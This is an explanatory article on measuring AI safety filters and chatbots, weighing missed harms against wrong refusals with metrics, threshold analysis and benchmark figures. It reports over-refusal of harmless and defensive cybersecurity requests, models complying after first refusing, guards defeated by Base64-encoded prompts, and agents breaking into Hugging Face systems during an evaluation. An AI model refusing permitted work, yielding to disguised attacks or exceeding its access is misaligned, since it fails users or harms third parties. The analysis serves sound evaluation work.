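# Weighing Missed Harms Against Wrong Refusals in AI Safety Evaluation

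## What errors can a safety filter or a refusing model make?

AI safety evaluation includes testing whether a system keeps harmful material, such as instructions for building a weapon, from people who ask for it. The two main safeguards are a filter around the model that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs, and training that teaches the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Either safeguard can fail by letting something harmful through (a miss) or by stopping something harmless (a false alarm). In a chatbot, a miss is harmful compliance, where the model gives harmful help, and a false alarm is a wrong refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. Much of the literature calls wrong refusals "over-refusal".

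A filter could avoid missing any harmful content by blocking everything, or avoid all false alarms by blocking nothing. Real systems fall between these extremes, and the easiest way to reduce one kind of error is usually to accept more of the other. Choosing a trade-off takes a judgment about harm, and evaluators have to count the two kinds of error separately before they can make it.

### Guard models and chatbots

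A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described one that Meta released openly. They further trained a small general-purpose language model on examples from a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, hand-labelled by Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system to find its faults). The guard reads a written list of forbidden categories, followed by a conversation. The first word of its output is either "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the application blocks whatever scores above it.

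Prompts and answers need separate labels. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A filter that checked only the question would probably not flag this exchange.

General-purpose models can also serve as safety filters. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked several models to choose between option A, "flag this content", and option B, "leave it alone", and used the relative probability of the letter A as the score. Choosing the more probable letter is equivalent to setting a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't account for how bad either error would be. Some filters don't return a probability. Microsoft's Azure service returned a severity from 0 to 6, so Inan and colleagues had to try each cut-off before they could compare the service with other filters.

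Chatbots have no such visible cut-off. Developers train them on examples of requests to decline, and the model generalises from those examples, well or badly. According to *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), developers usually change how often a model refuses by changing the share of refusals in the training data and training again. The wording of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock apology in a typical training example ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") from the reason that follows it. Models trained on the reasons alone had the lowest rates of wrong refusal, apparently because the stock phrases teach a model to react to surface cues.

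A researcher can still calculate a score for a chatbot's tendency to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases: P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), where x is the prompt and y runs over the list. The score leaves out refusals worded in other ways.

Most large deployed systems now combine the two safeguards, which makes it easy to lose track of which ones a test covered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety-trained models with separate classifiers that can interrupt an answer mid-generation, but the company ran its main disallowed-content tests without those classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of model weights under two names, with stricter safeguards around Fable, so the same weights can have two different sets of error rates.

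### The four outcomes

An item is either harmful or harmless, and a system either stops it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes.

| | System blocks or refuses | System lets through or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | Caught (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| Harmless item | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correctly passed (true negative, TN) |

"Positive" here means "harmful", just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also call false positives Type I errors and false negatives Type II errors. People easily confuse the two numbers (Jain and colleagues appear to use "Type II" for wrong refusals), so the plain names are safer.

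The table suits a filter, which can only block or allow. It suits a chatbot less well, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or helping. For example, it might explain why the request is dangerous or give a useless answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore records refusal and harm as separate labels. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They define the harmful-compliance rate as the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe response, and the over-refusal rate as the share of benign prompts that get a refusal, so a safe answer to a toxic prompt counts as neither error.

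### Two systems with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, so the prevalence (the share of harmful prompts, written π) is 10%. Systems A and B each make 50 mistakes on this set. System A passes 40 harmful prompts and blocks 10 harmless ones, while System B passes 5 harmful prompts and blocks 45 harmless ones.

| Measure | In words | Formula | System A | System B |
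|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of harmful prompts let through | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless prompts blocked | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.1% | 5% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of harmful prompts caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all prompts handled correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 95% | 95% |
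| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 70.6% | 79.2% |

Anyone who saw only the accuracy would take A and B for equals. But A lets through eight times as many harmful prompts as B does, and B turns away more than four times as many innocent users (if each prompt comes from a different person). The reason is visible once accuracy is written out in terms of the two error rates:

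accuracy = 1 − [π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

The bracket is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for A and 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.05 for B. A system that blocked nothing would still be 90% accurate on these prompts, because 90% of them are harmless.

F1 does distinguish A from B. It ignores the harmless prompts that a system correctly passes, so a large number of them cannot inflate it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". But F1 is a poor indicator of whether a system tends to miss harmful prompts or block harmless ones. A third system that missed 5 harmful prompts and blocked 74 harmless ones would have an F1 of 70.6%, the same as A's, despite making very different errors. *TRACE* also defines the false-positive and false-negative rates, which would distinguish this third system from A. Accuracy and F1 also each imply something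 about how serious one error is relative to the other.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.9 to a plain request for bomb-making instructions, 0.6 to the same request disguised as a scene in a novel, 0.7 to a film director's question about blowing up a fake hospital, and 0.1 to a question about cake. With the threshold at 0.8, the guard catches the plain request and misses the disguised one. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches both but also blocks the director's question. No threshold handles all four correctly, because a harmless item scores above a harmful one. When scores overlap like this, moving the threshold can only exchange missed harms for wrong refusals, or the reverse.

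*SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), reports the same pattern in its tests. A low threshold gave very high recall but lower precision, and raising it increased precision but lowered recall. F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.45. The paper suggests a lower threshold where safety is critical and a higher one in consumer applications, which is sensible because the threshold with the best F1 isn't necessarily the right one. *Mathematics of Data Science* makes the general point that the threshold is "a decision parameter, not a model parameter".

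A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the available trade-offs by plotting the share of harmful items caught (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the system blocks nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to the top right corner, where the system blocks everything. A filter that blocked items at random would trace the diagonal between those corners. The better a classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones, the closer its curve bends towards the top left corner, where it would catch every harmful item and raise no false alarms.

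System A is the point at 1.1% across and 60% up, and system B is the point at 5% across and 95% up. Neither is better on both axes. They could even be the same classifier at two thresholds, in which case a buyer choosing between them would be choosing a setting. A pair of error rates describes a system as configured, while a curve shows the rates its classifier could reach at different thresholds, but not which threshold the operator picked. The area under a curve, a common summary, doesn't show the operator's threshold either. Inan and colleagues mainly report the area under a related curve, precision against recall. This is useful for comparing classifiers, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and a guard in service runs at only one threshold at a time.

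A chatbot can have a curve, as a filter does, if its threshold for refusing can be adjusted. Jain and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations in which every response opened with a special marker, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The model learned to produce the marker first and then refuse or answer accordingly. An operator can make the model refuse only when the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a chosen value. The researchers tried a range of values on 1,000 queries the model should decline and 379 similar ones it should answer, and the rates of right and wrong refusal moved together, as they do for a filter. Many of those queries were unanswerable or rested on a false premise, so the refusals were not all about safety. An ordinary chatbot makes the same kind of trade-off, but its developers fixed the setting during training, and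 an outsider sees only the resulting errors.

### Error profiles

A system's error profile is the set of rates at which it makes each kind of error, broken down where it matters by severity, topic and affected group. Overall, A has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Hu also combines the two rates into a single score for "error direction", the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate, which is −0.39 for A and zero for B. The score helps identify systems that lean toward one kind of error, but it doesn't measure overall accuracy, since a system that got half of each kind of case wrong would also score zero.

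The breakdowns matter because an average can hide very different failures. A's 40 misses might all be crude insults or might all be requests for help with explosives. Inan and colleagues give results for each of six topics, from violence and hate to self-harm, and *TRACE* gives separate scores for English and Chinese. False alarms also need to be broken down by the group of people mentioned. Google warns in its guidance for developers that safety classifiers can wrongly flag text containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Abusive comments often contain those words, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

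A model that makes no errors will still refuse more prompts about one group than another if the test prompts mentioning the first group are more often hateful. Al Hasan and Biswas adjust for this by taking each group's refusal rates on benign and on toxic prompts and combining them using the same mix of the two for every group. Splitting results into subgroups also leaves few prompts in each. If the 100 harmful prompts in the worked example are split evenly over ten topics, each topic has ten prompts, and one extra miss changes its miss rate by ten percentage points.

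### From harmful-only tests to XSTest

An error profile needs both harmful and harmless test items, but for some years tests of language models concentrated on the harmful ones. Researchers collected prompts likely to draw out toxic text, or attacked models by hand, and counted how often the models produced harmful output. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on such a test. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) described that model in *XSTest* as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Users had already begun to notice models that came close to this. The paper's opening example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal substances.

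XSTest is a set of 450 short English questions that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. Of these, 250 are clearly safe but share vocabulary with unsafe requests. There are 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("kill time"), violence inside video games, definitions, historical events and questions about the private details of fictional characters. The other 200 are unsafe contrasts, each made by minimally editing a safe prompt, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The contrasts are needed because a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

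The annotators also marked each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A response counted as a partial refusal if, for example, the model first objected to "killing time" at the airport and then suggested ways to do it. The results again showed the trade-off between missed harms and wrong refusals, even though no threshold was involved. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety-minded system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) to a model made by Mistral, it complied with fewer unsafe requests but refused more safe ones.

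Later descriptions sometimes present XSTest as a test of wrong refusals only. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, write that it does not measure harmful compliance, which overlooks its 200 contrast prompts. But Röttger and colleagues say these prompts mainly serve to validate the findings on safe prompts and do not fully test safety. They add that XSTest has "negative predictive power", meaning that failing it exposes a specific weakness but passing it does not establish a general strength.

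*OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea with an automated pipeline for writing look-alike prompts at scale. It defines over-refusal as refusing when "a safe and plausible answer is possible". In one of its examples, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. In 2026, Hu used seven benchmarks, including XSTest, and balanced harmful and benign items in each so that no model could score well by flagging everything.

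Some safety tests still measure only one kind of error. The main metric in OpenAI's disallowed-content tests of July 2026 checks only whether the model produced forbidden content, so a model that refused every prompt would pass. Anthropic's tests of September 2026 include separate sets of harmful and benign requests. The model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its recent predecessors.

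## What do current models get wrong behind similar scores?

Two real models closely resemble Systems A and B, which are equally accurate but make opposite errors. When Hu tested language models as safety filters in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B classified 86.4% of items correctly and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini 85.6%. Qwen flagged 18.6% of the harmless items, compared with 9.7% for gpt-5.4-mini, but missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 19.4%. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would not know that each makes one kind of error about twice as often as the other model does.

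### General-purpose models as filters

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven public test sets, for a total of about 1,400, roughly half of them harmful. XSTest and WildGuard supply prompts, including some jailbreaks from WildGuard. BeaverTails supplies prompts with responses, Aegis supplies prompts and conversations, and ToxiChat supplies dialogue. ToxiGen consists of statements about social groups, and Ethics consists of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. Each item keeps the label from its original test set, so the meaning of "harmful" varies slightly between test sets.

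Hu asked six general-purpose models the same question about every item. All six are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Three other models served as reference points.

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini (reference) | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (reference) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
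| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reference) | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

The two lowest-scoring models make opposite errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones, including a claim that public schools should exclude disabled children. That claim contains no slur, so a model that relies on offensive vocabulary would not flag it.

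These are averages over seven different kinds of material, and some models mostly miss harm on one kind and mostly flag harmless items on another. On BeaverTails, Mistral-7B missed 38% of harmful items and flagged 22% of harmless ones. On ToxiGen, it missed almost nothing and flagged 61% of harmless statements. Operators filtering hate speech would therefore see different failures from the same model than operators filtering dangerous advice.

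The form of the question also affects which kind of error a model makes. For four models on three of the test sets, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" (normally A) and "leave it alone" (normally B), and the direction of error reversed in four of the twelve combinations. On Ethics, OLMo had flagged 3% of acceptable actions and missed 80% of immoral ones. After the swap it flagged 73% and missed 2%, apparently because it tends to answer B whatever B stands for. Llama still leaned towards false alarms after the swap, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, so a bias towards the letter A probably accounts for much of its 85% average. Rewording the instructions while keeping the letters in place reversed the direction in only one of the twelve combinations. The table is a fair comparison of models under one form of question, but its absolute rates could be quite different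 under another.

A model's performance as a filter also does not predict its behaviour as a chatbot. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of XSTest's safe prompts when asked to classify them. When Al Hasan and Biswas sent the same model those prompts as ordinary requests, it refused about 4%.

### Guard models

Models built for filtering do better on false alarms. Hu tested four guard models on the same items, but left out Ethics because these models are not designed for moral judgment.

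| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B raises the average false-alarm rate of the general-purpose models, but without it the average would still be about 23%, higher than the rate of any of the four guards. The problem with the guards is the harm they miss. Google's ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers many more types. That may be acceptable to an operator who needs only those four. WildGuard and Aegis missed far less, but their training data overlap with the test sets of the same names, which may inflate their results.

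*TRACE*, the benchmark for guard models from August 2026, covers the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, which Safety-Flag leaves out. This reasoning can contain harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. *TRACE* uses 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, with reasoning and answers from four models. Two of the four were altered copies with their refusals suppressed to ensure a supply of harmful text. Three larger models labelled everything by majority vote. Across 18 guards, the average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on reasoning.

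Llama Guard 2 and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 also have similar F1 scores on prompts, 70% and 73%, but they make opposite errors. Llama Guard 2 mostly raises false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 mostly misses harm. A developer who upgraded would see a slightly better score and might not notice the change in errors.

A few guards kept both errors fairly low. PolyGuard-8B, for example, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. But its F1 on prompts, 91% overall, fell below 5% on those that an attacker had disguised with a simple code such as Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters). Both sizes of ShieldGemma had an F1 of 47% on the coded prompts, identical to two decimal places, as one would expect if both had flagged everything.

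Hu's tests and *TRACE* disagree about ShieldGemma 9B. In Hu's tests it had the lowest false-alarm rate of any guard but missed half the harm, while in *TRACE* it blocks large amounts of safe content and misses comparatively little harm. The two studies used different items and may have prompted the model differently, but neither study explains the gap. Llama Guard 3 leans towards missing harm in both studies, so that finding seems more dependable.

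### Chatbots that refuse and comply

For chatbots, the most extensive measurement of both errors is the audit that Al Hasan and Biswas published in May 2026. They collected over 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. (A second judge agreed closely about refusals and much less about harm.) The results on prompts from OR-Bench, 80,359 of them harmless and 655 toxic, show how widely the models differ:

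| Model | Wrong refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly ever refuses a harmless request but gives harmful help with almost a third of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B does roughly the opposite. Qwen2.5-32B does well on both counts, and Airavata, a model developed for India, does badly on both.

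Oddly, Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench but under 2% of those from XSTest. The judge's instructions count an evasive reply as a refusal, so some of these "refusals" may come from a weak model failing to address the question. Such replies would still be unhelpful, but better safety training would not fix them.

The audit also concludes that a model family behaves similarly across generations, with Llama cautious and Qwen permissive. The figures support this only loosely. On ToxiGen, the wrong-refusal rate rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 17.1% in Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% in Llama 3.1, while harmful compliance stayed close to zero. Buyers probably can't assume that a new version will refuse as often as the last.

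### Must a safer model refuse more?

The answer seems to be in the table, where Qwen2.5-32B is both safer and less prone to wrong refusals than most of the other models. Al Hasan and Biswas go further and call the two failures "effectively orthogonal". Across their models, the two failure rates had a correlation of −0.03, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relationship.

*OR-Bench* had reported a very different result in 2024. Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means the two rankings are identical). A trade-off gives a positive correlation here and a negative one in the audit, because *OR-Bench* counts toxic prompts refused and the audit counts harmful answers given. The paper concludes that, for most models, greater safety comes with more wrong refusals.

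Five models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to check whether the measurements conflict.

| Model | Hard safe prompts refused in *OR-Bench* | Toxic prompts answered in *OR-Bench* | Wrong refusals in the audit | Harmful compliance in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.3% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
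| Qwen1.5-7B | 39.2% | 15.0% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

In both studies, the three models that refuse most let the fewest harmful requests through, and the two that refuse least let the most through. The studies' disagreement about the correlation must therefore come largely from the other models. *OR-Bench* tested mainstream models from 2023 and 2024, which mostly differ in how cautious they are. The audit adds the Qwen2.5 models, which make few errors of either kind, and several smaller regional models, such as Airavata and Teuken, which make many of both. Models that do well or badly on both kinds of error push the correlation in the opposite direction from differences in caution, so the two effects can cancel out.

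The near-zero correlation is largely due to one model, Airavata. The audit's results table lists 22 models, and the published correlation matches the figures with Llama-3.3-70B left out. Removing Airavata as well changes the correlation from −0.03 to about −0.40. Keeping Airavata but using ranks, as *OR-Bench* does, gives about −0.3. With so few models, a correlation of that size could still be chance, but "orthogonal" is too strong a word for a result that depends so much on one unusual model.

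Near-zero rates of harmful answers weaken the relationship further. Five of the audit's models gave no harmful answer to any of the 655 toxic prompts, yet their wrong-refusal rates ran from 0.2% to 10.4%. Refusing more can't reduce measured misses below zero, so differences in caution among these five appear only as differences in wrong refusals. Zero out of 655 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, and harder prompts might separate the five.

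The studies also count different things. *OR-Bench* treats a toxic prompt as accepted whenever the model doesn't refuse it, whereas the audit counts only answers that were actually unsafe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first method gives 9.0% and the second gives 0.5%. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found a larger gap in a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna. The model explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful scientific requests, but only 2.7% of the requests succeeded. It neither refused nor usefully answered the remaining half or so. A model that tends to refuse requests in general will score high on both of *OR-Bench*'s measures, so some of the 0.89 reflects that tendency rather than protection from harm.

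The choice of safe prompts greatly affects refusal rates but seems to have little effect on how models rank. *OR-Bench* used about 1,000 hard prompts for its headline result, each refused by at least three of a group of large models. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of these prompts but only 6.8% of the full set of 80,000. *OR-Bench* gives results on the full set for 20 of its models, and for those the rank correlation between refusals of safe prompts and refusals of toxic ones is still about 0.88.

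*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) later found much the same with newer models. It tested 24 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, on freshly generated prompts and reports a strong link between safety and over-refusal. Its safety score also depends on whether a model refuses.

### Trade-offs within one system

To find out what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious, researchers have to change that model and measure both errors again, because a correlation across models can't show the effect. Most of these experiments find that more caution leads to more wrong refusals.

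*OR-Bench* gave four models a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more safe ones, but the ratio between the two increases varied widely. GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and 55 points more of the hard safe ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20 and 10 points more, respectively. Most of the jailbreak defences the researchers tried also increased refusals of safe prompts.

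Training a model to resist attacks can also increase wrong refusals. *TRACE: Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure* (2026), which is unrelated to the guard-model benchmark, describes a way to train models to resist attacks spread over several messages. As the researchers raised one training setting on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of these attacks fell from 31% to 24%, but wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 12% to 48%. The original model's wrong refusal rate was 5%.

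But the increase in wrong refusals depends on the training method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods that gave a model about the same protection on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After training with one method, the model refused 99% of *OR-Bench*'s hard safe prompts. With the other, it refused 66%, close to the rate before training. At most one of these methods therefore offers the best available trade-off between missed harms and wrong refusals.

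A system prompt or training setting often moves a model along its ROC curve, while a better method or model can reach a higher curve. Models at different points on similar curves will show a strong trade-off when compared with one another, but models on very different curves may show none. *OR-Bench*'s results include examples of both. Mistral Large and GPT-4-turbo refused similar shares of hard safe prompts (10% and 13%), but Mistral Large answered 27% of toxic prompts and GPT-4-turbo answered 3.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard safe prompts. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 44%, while the share of toxic prompts answered rose only from 1.9% to 3.0%.

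So a safer model doesn't have to refuse more, at least on prompts where a careful reader could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a careful reader can't always tell. A short program that demonstrates a security flaw is useful both for repairing the software and for attacking it, and the two requests may read the same. If they do, better judgment won't help the model distinguish them, because the prompt doesn't contain the information it would need.

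Recent models look worst in cybersecurity. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities. Explaining a flaw counted as safe, and writing a working exploit counted as unsafe. Demonstrations were classed as safe or unsafe depending on how much work experts thought an attacker would still have to do. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the unsafe tasks that the researchers could check. The line between safe and unsafe is debatable, since pairs of expert ratings fell on the same side of it 82% of the time.

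Wrong refusals of this kind have already had practical consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models then refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models.

### What the test items leave out

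Most of these figures come from short, public, English test items, which makes them limited evidence of how a system performs in use. Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary traffic than in Safety-Flag's balanced sets, so false alarms would make up a far larger share of what a filter blocks.

Public test items become less useful over time because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and because they may be too easy for newer models. Deniz and colleagues found average safety scores of 97.5% and above on two widely used collections of tests, which leaves little room to tell models apart. On those older tests, scores for the different sizes of Google's Gemma 3 differed by only 1.1 percentage points. On new prompts, the smallest model scored 93.8% and the largest 85.5%, so the largest was noticeably less safe, a difference that barely showed on the older tests.

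English results may not carry over to other languages, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards got a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones.

Single-question tests also count a refusal as a success even if the model would later carry out the request. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests models that use tools over long conversations, and measures how often they carry out a harmful request after first refusing it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 8% of its initial refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5 after 47% and Mistral Large 3 after 60%.

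Finally, most of the models in Safety-Flag and the 21-model audit date from 2023 to early 2025, and the audit includes no closed models. Its figures for Llama 2 or Qwen2.5 are good evidence that models with similar scores can make different errors, but little evidence of how often the models most people now use miss harms or wrongly refuse requests.

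## What does a single score assume about the cost of errors?

Ranking two systems that make different errors requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Anyone who ranks them by a single score has made that decision, often without noticing. Systems A and B, the hypothetical filters that each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 prompts, tie on accuracy, but B scores higher on F1, 79% to 71%. The results differ because accuracy and F1 weigh misses against false alarms differently.

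### Regret

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) express the common scores in terms of regret, the average cost of a system's errors compared with making none. They take their costs from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm arrives, and being caught unprepared costs a larger amount, L. Even with perfect forecasts, preparing for each storm costs C, so a miss adds only L − C. If L = 1 and c = C/L, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. One miss is then as bad as (1 − c)/c false alarms. This is the cost ratio λ, so c = 1/(1 + λ).

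For a filter that faces a share π of harmful items:

regret = c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate

A's regret is 0.01c + 0.04(1 − c) and B's is 0.045c + 0.005(1 − c). The two are equal only when c is 1/2. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, A's regret is over four times B's. If the ratio is reversed, B's regret is over three times A's.

An operator can also use c to set the threshold if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of items with a score of 0.3 are harmful, and so on. Blocking an item that has a probability p of being harmful has an expected loss of c(1 − p), and letting it through has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c, so the best threshold is c. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, and a threshold of 0.1 treats a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong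 refusal.

### Accuracy

With c at 1/2, regret is half the share of items that the system gets wrong, so:

accuracy = 1 − 2 × (regret at c = 1/2)

At λ = 1, A and B both have a regret of 0.025, which corresponds to their 95% accuracy. Ranking systems by accuracy means accepting λ = 1, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, which most legal systems reject.

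Some researchers instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. This weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of its class, so one miss counts as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms, or nine in the worked example. There, B scores 95% and A scores 79%. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, considers both conventions almost certainly inappropriate because researchers adopt them for convenience, without considering how serious the errors are.

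### F1

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 120/170 for A and 190/240 for B, so harmless prompts that a system correctly passes don't affect it. The cost ratio implied by F1 is harder to see than the one implied by accuracy, because it changes with the score. The denominator of F1 is the number of harmful items plus the number of blocked items. Blocking one more item adds 1 to the denominator and, if the item has a probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, just as a student's average rises with any mark above it. The way to maximise F1 is to block every item whose probability of harm is more than half the best F1 reachable, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved for calibrated scores. Since the cheapest threshold is 1/(1 + λ), the implied cost ratio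 is:

λ = 2 / (best F1) − 1

A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.4, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, which implies that a miss is four times as bad. The implied weight of a miss therefore depends on the quality of the classifier, although a miss does the same harm in both cases. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based rules, where the threshold depends only on the costs.

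The formula also applies to systems with fixed thresholds. At any given F1, catching one more harmful item makes up for 2/F1 − 1 extra false alarms, which is 1.83 for A and 1.53 for B. This explains why the third system described earlier has the same F1 as A. It makes 64 more false alarms than A and 35 fewer misses, so the two systems are equally good if a miss is 64/35, or 1.83, times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, the third system is better.

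F1 can't exceed 1, so λ can't fall below 1, and no one can use F1 to express the view that wrong refusals are worse than misses. F1 also can't give misses a much larger weight than wrong refusals unless the classifier is terrible. For λ to be 100, the best F1 would have to be about 0.02. As guard models improve, ranking them by F1 gets closer to treating the two errors as equal. PolyGuard-8B, for example, had an F1 of 91% on *TRACE*'s prompts overall, where one more catch is worth 1.2 false alarms. On the prompts disguised with a simple code, its F1 was below 5%, where one more catch is worth at least 39. The relative weight of a miss is therefore over thirty times higher on the encoded prompts, even though encoding a request for a weapon doesn't make missing it thirty times worse.

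Lipton and colleagues also point out that, when the goal is to maximise F1, the decision about one item can depend on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being harmful should be blocked if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, because the threshold there is about a third. They also note that a classifier that can't distinguish harmful from harmless items gets its best F1 by flagging everything. On the worked example's prompts, blocking all 1,000 gives an F1 of 18% and blocking none gives zero, whereas accuracy would favour blocking none.

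Variants of F1 that give recall more weight raise the price of a miss, but the price still varies with the classifier.

### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve can be interpreted as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which involves no costs. Costs become relevant when researchers use the area to judge how well the classifier would work as a filter, on the grounds that the area averages over all thresholds.

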